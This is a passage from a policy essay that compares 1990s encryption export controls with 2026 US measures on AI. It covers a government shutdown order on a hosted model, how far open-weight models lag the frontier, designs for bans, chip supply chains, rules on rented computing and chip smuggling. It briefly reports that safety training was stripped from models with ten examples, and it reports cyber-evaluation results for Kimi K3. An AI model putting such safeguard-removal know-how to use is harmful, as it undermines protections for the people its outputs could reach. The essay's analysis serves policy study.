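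A week later the government withdrew the order, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" until policymakers make clear rules.

Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules also ended without a final ruling, but only after years of litigation in which judges wrote opinions that lawyers still argue over. Legion's suit produced no such opinions. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly to litigate, but the plaintiff has to keep the case going. Most businesses have little reason to pay for that once their software works again.

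The government also gained a lot without a ruling. Anthropic changed its safeguards and made its promises while the order was in force. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and described the limit as a short-term step. Software publishers had made a similar bargain over 40-bit keys in 1992. In both periods, companies that needed the department's goodwill agreed to limits Congress had never enacted.

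### The off switch and PGP

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* compares the order with the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. In its account, those lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code. That overstates the result, because no appeals court left a binding ruling on the encryption rules. According to the article, the new step is applying rules written for separate transfers to a service that anyone can call at any time. The difference between a transfer and a service makes enforcement easier for the government.

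Anthropic could stop Fable everywhere on a Friday evening, and when it later changed a safeguard, the change reached every user. The officials who regulated encryption never had this kind of control, except over devices they had designed themselves. Convicting Zimmermann, for example, wouldn't have disabled any copies of PGP.

Cutting off access to a hosted model is effective but hard to sustain. Most people noticed no loss from the encryption controls, and the government kept them for decades. The order against Anthropic took away a tool that people were using that day, including foreign staff at American companies and security teams in allied countries. Rozenshtein observed on 15 June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The government kept the order on Fable in force for eighteen days.

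### Reactions abroad

Some effects in other countries are well documented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies lost tools they had been using for cyber defence. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI during the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm its own AI companies and the economies that build on them.

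Competitors also used the episode in their advertising. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana offered a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, two days after the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three releases as responses to the order. Sakana's advertising plainly was a response, but Z.ai and Rio can't have developed their models because of the order, since nobody trains and tests a large model in a day or two. The order may have affected when those models came out and how their makers presented them.

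Graylin and Rosenwasser also claim that users worldwide have lost trust and that the loss "will be difficult to repair". They cite no survey, cancelled contract or sales figure from before and after the order. They do point out that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and price is an obvious alternative explanation. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service for switching between models, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or a ministry would.

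Similarly, nobody measured how many customers the encryption controls drove away. Foreign buyers in the 1990s worried that American products were too weak to protect them. The order against Anthropic gave them a different reason to leave, since they now worry that an American product may stop working. A government that downloads GLM-5.2 avoids that risk for as long as it can run the model, but it would still depend on Beijing to allow the release of a better one.

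## Can open-weight models be restricted?

Foreign availability became one of the best arguments against the encryption rules because American companies could point to foreign products their customers might buy instead. However, it had no legal force against the rules.

The National Research Council examined the question in 1996 in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study requested by Congress. Thirteen of the 16 committee members received classified briefings. The committee relied on briefings, testimony and existing market surveys and did not count products itself. It found that foreigners could easily get separate encryption programs from non-American suppliers, but that American companies dominated the market for word processors, databases and operating systems with built-in encryption. Export controls still had some effect on those everyday products, so the committee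 recommended relaxing the rules gradually instead of abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit keys to become easy to export immediately.

The George Washington University survey of June 1999 counted 805 foreign cryptographic products from 35 countries, 149 more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. The survey updated an industry database begun in 1993. The university carried it out with the research division of Network Associates, an American company that owned PGP at the time and had an interest in the result.

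The count doesn't show how many people used the products. But a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption in 1999 could choose from suppliers in dozens of countries, and the US government could not have blocked them all.

### How far behind are open models?

For AI, the test depends on how good a model a foreigner can download without dealing with an American company. Evaluators usually measure this as a lag, the number of months between the release of a leading open model and that of the closed model that scores about the same. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for skill at cyberattacks. Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek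 V4 Pro in April 2026 and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July.

| Evaluator | Open models | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
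| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 91. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44 and 60. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and the questions sometimes leak into its training data, so unpublished tests probably better show how it handles new work.

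CAISI combines its results with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales ability so that every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That makes GPT-5.5's odds about fourteen times as high, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. At the current pace of development, an eight-month delay amounts to a large difference in ability.

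The gap between open models and the frontier is smallest just after a strong open model comes out, and usually grows until the next one. It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking over time. Epoch AI's latest estimate of the average general lag is slightly longer than the three months it found in an earlier analysis, while AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

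None of these evaluators finds a lag of a full year. So if a leading closed model could do something a year ago, a foreigner can probably download a model today that does it about as well. The US government might still keep newer abilities from spreading, but it can't do so by regulating American open-weight models, because the best open models come from China. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that one Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen, has passed a billion downloads and is the starting point for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights.

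### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in comparisons by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text comparison, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 while costing 40 percent less. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity.

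K3's weights came out as promised. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models closely, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download. Loading that file would take at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so few people can run K3 at home, though anyone may download it.

K3 did less well in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The evaluators asked it to write attack code for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved full control, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one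 of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so K3's success there doesn't mean it can break into a well-run company. It does suggest that anyone with the hardware to run it now has a tool for attacking small, badly protected networks once they have a foothold. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi put the model's overall lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six.

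### What would a ban cover?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026), published in November on the national-security law site Lawfare, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. People use the word "ban" for at least four measures, each of which would bind different people.

A ban on domestic release would bind American developers. The government would notice most breaches at once, because publishing a model means telling people where to download it, and few organisations could have trained it. Officials could order American sites to delete models already published, but users at home and abroad would keep their copies. The free-speech objections to controlling weights apply most directly to such a ban. Requiring an export licence for open weights would have much the same effect, since a public download reaches foreigners. An essay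 in Just Security argues that developers would have to check every downloader's identity, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. US export law currently has no dedicated control on weights of any kind. The rule that formally removed the earlier control, 4E091, took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A bar on foreign models would bind American users, which goes further than the encryption rules did. During the crypto wars the government restricted exports but left Americans free to import and use any cipher they liked. Enforcement would be hard because a company running a downloaded model on its own servers sends nothing back to the developer, and an engineer can fine-tune the model and rename it. Auditors might find it at a bank or government contractor, but private users aren't audited. Officials would have to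 rely on people to delete copies they had already downloaded.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains why the law also makes restriction difficult. Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List would restrict what Americans may send to the company, but wouldn't stop them downloading K3. An order under the emergency-powers statute would be open to challenge under the statute's exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks the government would do better in court with rules on purchases and services, such as those it applied to Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company.

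Duties on hosts would apply to companies that store weights for download or run open models for paying customers. Lawfare mentions liability for hosting Chinese models as one idea in the July debate. Breaches would be fairly easy to detect because hosting companies have to advertise the models they offer, and a cloud provider could remove a model from its service in an afternoon. This measure has no close equivalent in encryption because users ran PGP on their own computers, whereas most users of a model the size of K3 have to rent the hardware. The duties would not affect people who own enough chips or use smaller models, and customers could turn to hosts abroad.

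Required tests before release would bind developers of the most capable models and could cover both open and closed ones. A regulator could quickly spot an untested model by comparing new releases with a register of completed tests. The tests would have to account for people removing the safeguards once they have the weights. They would not affect copies already in circulation, so a failed test matters only if it delays the release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out. The joint assessment of K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, but neither government had the authority to make a Chinese company wait.

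### The dispute of July 2026

The Trump administration reacted to K3 by threatening Moonshot. As Stout recounts, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on 22 July that Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were under consideration. If Kratsios meant Fable 5, it had been publicly available for only about eighteen days before K3's launch, three of them before the June order and fifteen after it. That might be long enough to influence the last stages of training, but hardly long enough to build a model of K3's size.

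Technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they want the government to avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask it to pay for shared datasets and computing power, and to address unlawful distillation with targeted rules.

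Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and dozens of start-ups on the list build products on models they didn't pay to train. Google and OpenAI are less obvious supporters, because they compete with open models. Both signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

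Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or the Chinese army. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

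His description is fair in that none of these measures bans open models as a category. But if a model that fails the test can't be released, the rule bans that model. A model could also fail as an open release but pass as a hosted service, because a host can monitor users and withdraw access. Amodei says testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and mentions research on making them safer.

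Anthropic has an interest in its own proposals, since it sells closed models and the proposals would burden Chinese rivals. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses both open and closed models, notes that a rich company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. The firm considers Amodei's exemption for less capable models the right answer in principle, as long as AI companies don't set the threshold alone.

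Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, had already criticised open weights on economic grounds. In a post of 17 July, copied in full by onusoz (2026), he called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that free models discourage investment in the next generation of paid ones. If open models came to dominate, he expected the state to end up providing AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism". He still thought a ban was silly. He predicted that the administration would have its agencies issue vague warnings about Chinese models until regulated companies stopped using them. On safety, he judged K3's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible, to be too small to notice, though he expected that to change with later models.

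In a reply on Truth on the Market, a law-and-economics blog, Stout argues that private companies often supply free goods and make money from related products, as they did with Linux, which became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. He thinks Ball can't claim both that frontier models remain far more valuable and that free models will destroy the incentive to build them. He considers it competition if customers prefer the free version.

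Spending so far supports Stout's view, since Anthropic spent far more on compute in the quarter K3 appeared than in all of 2023. That doesn't disprove Ball's claim about the long run, because companies committed much of this money earlier. Linux is also an imperfect precedent, because volunteers and companies could build it in small pieces, whereas someone has to pay for an entire training run before there is a model to share. Moonshot needs paying subscribers or a patient backer to fund another.

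Ball's employer, OpenAI, sells closed models, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* observes that many commentators have reasons to play down open ones. Interconnects has itself taken a side by signing the industry letter. OpenAI also signed it, a week after Ball's post, so his views were evidently not company policy.

By September the argument had become more practical. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still help if applied "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage of production or supply that few parties control and that is hard to bypass. By that standard, published weights are about the worst place to apply a control. The government has more control over what developers need to build a model, above all chips, and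 perhaps access to a stronger model for distillation. The Commerce Department moved in this direction in November by tightening controls on chips and rented computing power. Stout would not go as far. He considers the chip controls expensive measures that only cause delay, and would leave model providers to police their own customers, though providers have not yet managed to stop distillation.

### One government or several

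An American ban on open releases would repeat the mistake of the 1990s export controls on encryption, except that foreign products are already ahead this time. Another essay in Just Security warns that a ban probably wouldn't slow China and would lead universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere to build on Chinese models.

An agreement among governments is more promising for AI than it was for encryption. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact of 33 countries, to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member applied the limit as it saw fit, China and Israel weren't members, and the pact exempted software in the public domain. A programmer in any country could also have written the next PGP. By contrast, the leading open-weight models in all these evaluations come from a few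 Chinese companies, which a single government can regulate. If Washington and Beijing agreed to test models for a particular danger before release, the agreement would cover nearly every developer now able to publish a near-frontier model.

Each government could also check on the other quite easily by downloading and testing openly released models. Neither could verify the models that the other keeps secret. Amodei considers those the greater danger, so an agreement on open weights would not address his main worry.

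The harder problem is whether both governments want the same thing. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, because a pandemic would harm it too. But Beijing also has reasons to keep its models open, including the foreign users they attract. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes regulators in July trying to balance competitiveness against security and control. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft export rules that followed in October as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Beijing could use the rules to carry out an agreement, but they don't commit it to one.

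An agreement would also need more members over time, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Within a few years, as many countries as appeared in the 1999 encryption survey could have a company able to build and publish a model as capable as K3.

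## Do chips give AI controls a hold that encryption controls lacked?

A company that wants to build a rival to K3 needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of factories can make them. Encryption needed no such chips, and PGP ran on the home computers of 1991, because a cipher does only a little arithmetic on each piece of text. To deny foreigners strong encryption by controlling hardware, the US government would have had to ban computer sales to them.

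In cryptography, the eavesdropper needed the most computing power, because they had to try billions of keys. A shortage of fast computers would therefore have hindered the NSA more than the people it monitored. In AI, it is the developer who needs fast computers. A home computer with a good graphics card might perform 5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, and at that speed a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 63,000 years.

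The Clipper chip was partly an attempt to create a hardware chokepoint. Its cipher was secret and came only inside a tamper-resistant chip, so anyone who wanted the cipher had to accept that the government kept a copy of the key. But customers could use ordinary encryption software instead. Frontier AI developers have no similar substitute for advanced chips, at least for now.

### How an AI chip gets made

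The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, then directs it with mirrors, because glass lenses would absorb it. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades getting this to work in a factory. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping these machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

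The Taiwanese company TSMC uses ASML's machines to make chips that other companies design. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC had about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. For the most advanced chips, the usual estimate of TSMC's share is around 90 percent. A competitor would need a factory costing about $20 billion and then years of practice, because making a chip takes hundreds of steps and a small error in any of them can ruin it. Samsung and Intel own the same ASML machines but still trail TSMC.

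AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The research firm Counterpoint put SK Hynix's share of shipments at 62 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Connecting a dozen very thin chips with thousands of vertical wires is the hardest step, since one bad layer can spoil the stack.

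Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google and Amazon design their own, mainly for their own data centres, and AMD sells a rival line. Nvidia's lead depends heavily on its software, which programmers have used since 2007 and which ties their code to Nvidia's chips. Even so, chip design is easier to enter than chipmaking, because design depends more on skilled engineers than on rare machinery. Huawei already designs capable AI chips in China, and its main difficulty is getting enough of them made.

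Any country with land, electricity and money can build a data centre, so this stage is the easiest to move. At present, though, roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters is in the United States and about 15 percent is in China, according to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers are all outside the United States. The US government claims legal authority over their products because the companies use American technology, but in practice it also needs their governments' help. The United States and its allies therefore control the chokepoint together, and a serious quarrel among them would weaken that control.

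### The case for controlling compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for using this supply chain to control AI. It argues that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs because officials can detect, withhold and count it, and because few companies supply it.

Officials can control chips in several ways that were impossible with encryption software. The largest clusters are the easiest to detect. The 50,000 chips that could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks would draw roughly 70 megawatts with their cooling, as much as a town, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. A seller can withhold chips from one customer without affecting the rest, and the customers who do get chips cannot copy them. Inspectors can also count a data centre's chips and multiply by their rated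 speed and the time available to get an upper limit on how much training it could have done.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that export controls work reasonably well on objects that officials can trace but badly on software. He thinks downloadable weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", so governments should move their controls to hardware. He argues that restricting open releases would mostly push people towards foreign providers, smuggled chips and unmonitored models. He also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on both an open-weight model and a hosted model that customers could fine-tune, so a ban on open weights would solve only part of the problem.

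The comparison with encryption fits published weights well, but not weights that only their developer holds. Gomes wants new chips that can verify how people use them, an idea somewhat like the Clipper chip. But he also reports that free tools already let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, which doesn't contain such chips. Hardware controls therefore work on large clusters but do little to restrict models run on laptops.

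### Four years of chip rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered a chip only if it calculated fast enough and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100, then its best chip, but had slower connections. The H800 was an export edition, like Netscape's 40-bit browser, but it was much more useful, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

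A year later the bureau closed that gap. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the bureau replaced connection speed with performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its size. The bureau also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, to catch chips rerouted to China through other countries.

Later rules covered more of the supply chain. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. It also emerged that year that TSMC had made parts of AI processors for a customer who apparently passed them to Huawei. In January 2025 the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out how chip factories and packaging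 companies should check whose designs they were making.

The US government changed its policy on sales of finished chips more than once. In April 2025, it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China with about 15 percent of the H100's rated speed. In August, as Gomes recounts, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Then the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, which has almost seven times the H20's rated speed. The bureau capped shipments of each product to China at half the American volume and required buyers to screen remote users.

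Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for such sales much as software companies argued for encryption exports in the 1990s. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) quotes him as saying that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". The argument has some merit, because a protected market gives Huawei customers it might otherwise lose. But a Chinese developer who can't get Nvidia's chips has few good alternatives, whereas a foreign customer in 1999 could choose among hundreds of cryptographic products.

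### The rule on rented computing

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. They lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global estimate in The Korea Times. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this seemed lawful because the bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside export law. An October 2023 rule barred exports of chips to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China, but it did not say whether that covered renting out the chips' computing power.

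The bureau's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of processing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Linked data centres count as one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Suppliers must learn who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre won't say, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that an intermediary can't avoid the rule by using the chips to train a model and supplying that model to a Chinese company.

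Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for the chips themselves, no matter who uses them. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

The rule leaves out data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never left the country. It wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas that it can't rent in Johor. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress still has not passed. The bureau nevertheless claims that the 2023 rule already forbade exports to a data centre if a Chinese company was using more than half of its computing power. If a court agreed, some companies that built data centres in Southeast Asia believing otherwise would have been breaking the law for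 three years.

### What 12 million units can do

The bureau measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, to exceed the limit.

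For 16-bit training, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run training job might use 40 percent of their rated speed, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the job would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and at that rate it would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

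The bureau's stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models, and a cluster below this limit is far too small to train a frontier model. It would take 37 years to supply the estimated 246 million chip-hours used to train Grok 4. But it could repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about five months, and improving algorithms will let it do more each year. A developer could rent 700 chips in each of several unrelated data centres, but using them together on one training run would probably make the centres "linked".

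The limit is low by the standards of earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary customer buy 26.9 million units a year without a licence, and its quota for a middle-tier country would have been 790 million units, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie. The US government has approved sales of about 880,000 H200s and similar chips to buyers in China, according to congressional records cited by The Korea Times. That is more than a thousand times as many chips as a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence. If all the approved chips ran in one cluster at 40 percent of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in three or four days. In practice the chips would go to many buyers, and the records show approvals, not deliveries.

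If the main aim is to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models, the approvals could undo much of what the rule on renting achieves. The two policies aren't strictly contradictory, though, because officials can refuse either kind of licence and the newest chips remain off limits in China.

### Smuggling

Later criminal cases have undercut Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's May 2025 claim that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. He argued that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons and nobody can put one in a backpack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion’* (2025). In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. In the Texas case that The Korea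 Times describes, smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with a made-up company's. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* traces its origins to 2023, when a Chinese gaming company set up a Singapore unit that began buying Nvidia chips in bulk. The Commerce Department started investigating in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments for eight more months, according to a New York Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia says it had the department's permission. Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal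 Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on chips, according to Shilov, and allegedly either sent them to China or let Chinese companies use them remotely. Remote use may have been legal until the rule of November 2026. People often give $2 billion as the value of the chips Megaspeed smuggled, but nobody has shown publicly how many entered China.

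Even so, at about $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, $2 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. That is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ten weeks, so even a few cases of that size would matter a great deal.

However, smuggling does less damage to chip controls than it did to encryption controls. A single copy of PGP that got abroad could supply every user there, so the government gained nothing by stopping the next one. Chips can't be copied, so a smuggler who wants more needs another shipment and must risk arrest again. An enforcement agency that stops half the traffic therefore halves the supply. Nvidia announced on 30 November that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use a tool that checks where its chips are.

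### Shortage in China

Chinese factories make AI chips too, but they depend on older lithography machines. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. The first figure comes from an official defending the controls and the second is a company's plan, so neither is a reliable count. But if Nvidia and AMD delivered all 880,000 approved chips, those chips would add more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

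Developers in China say the shortage is real. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models at the time, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put enormous amounts into research. He gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Moonshot also had to turn away paying customers after it launched K3, which suggests that the shortage is more than a convenient excuse for trailing.

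The shortage shows in the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as many. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Efficient design, distillation and the use of methods that others have already found partly explain this small gap. Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but by much less than the difference in compute would suggest.

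DeepSeek's R1 is a poor test of whether export controls can prevent highly capable models, though Gomes treats it as proof that they can't. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. A developer limited to Chinese-made chips would be a better test.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues more moderately that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment slow China down but can no longer determine who leads in AI. As evidence, it cites the popularity of Chinese models, which made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. That share is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how much better the models would have been with more chips.

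### The fast computers of the 1990s

The US government did restrict hardware during the crypto wars, through separate rules on powerful computers. It worried mainly that foreign militaries might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, or above 7,000 to a civilian one, in about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India.

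Ordinary computers soon reached the export limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks, boasting that the limits covered a desktop computer. Presidents Clinton and Bush repeatedly raised the threshold, which reached 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. That was 95 times the military limit of 1996, a doubling about every eleven months. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link several permitted computers into a more powerful one.

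This is a closer precedent for chip controls than encryption is, but a discouraging one. A fixed limit on TPP will become outdated in the same way. Four of Nvidia's latest server racks already exceed 12 million units, and once a single rack does, the limit will apply to very small facilities. Officials will then have reason to raise the limit as chips get faster, but also to lower it as algorithms improve.

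But the computers of the 1990s were easier to replace. Millions of people bought new PCs every few years, and their spending funded the processors that overtook the export limits. Households don't buy large clusters of AI chips, although there is some overlap with consumer products. The October 2023 rule covered one of Nvidia's gaming cards, the RTX 4090, and the company made a slightly slower version for China.

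The purpose of the controls matters too. A control on computers fast enough to simulate a nuclear explosion failed once a buyer had one, because that computer would always be fast enough. If chip controls are meant to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, officials can stop controlling older chips as better ones appear and still keep part of the lead. They couldn't do this if the aim were to stop anyone from ever training a model of a given ability.

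### Running a model that already exists

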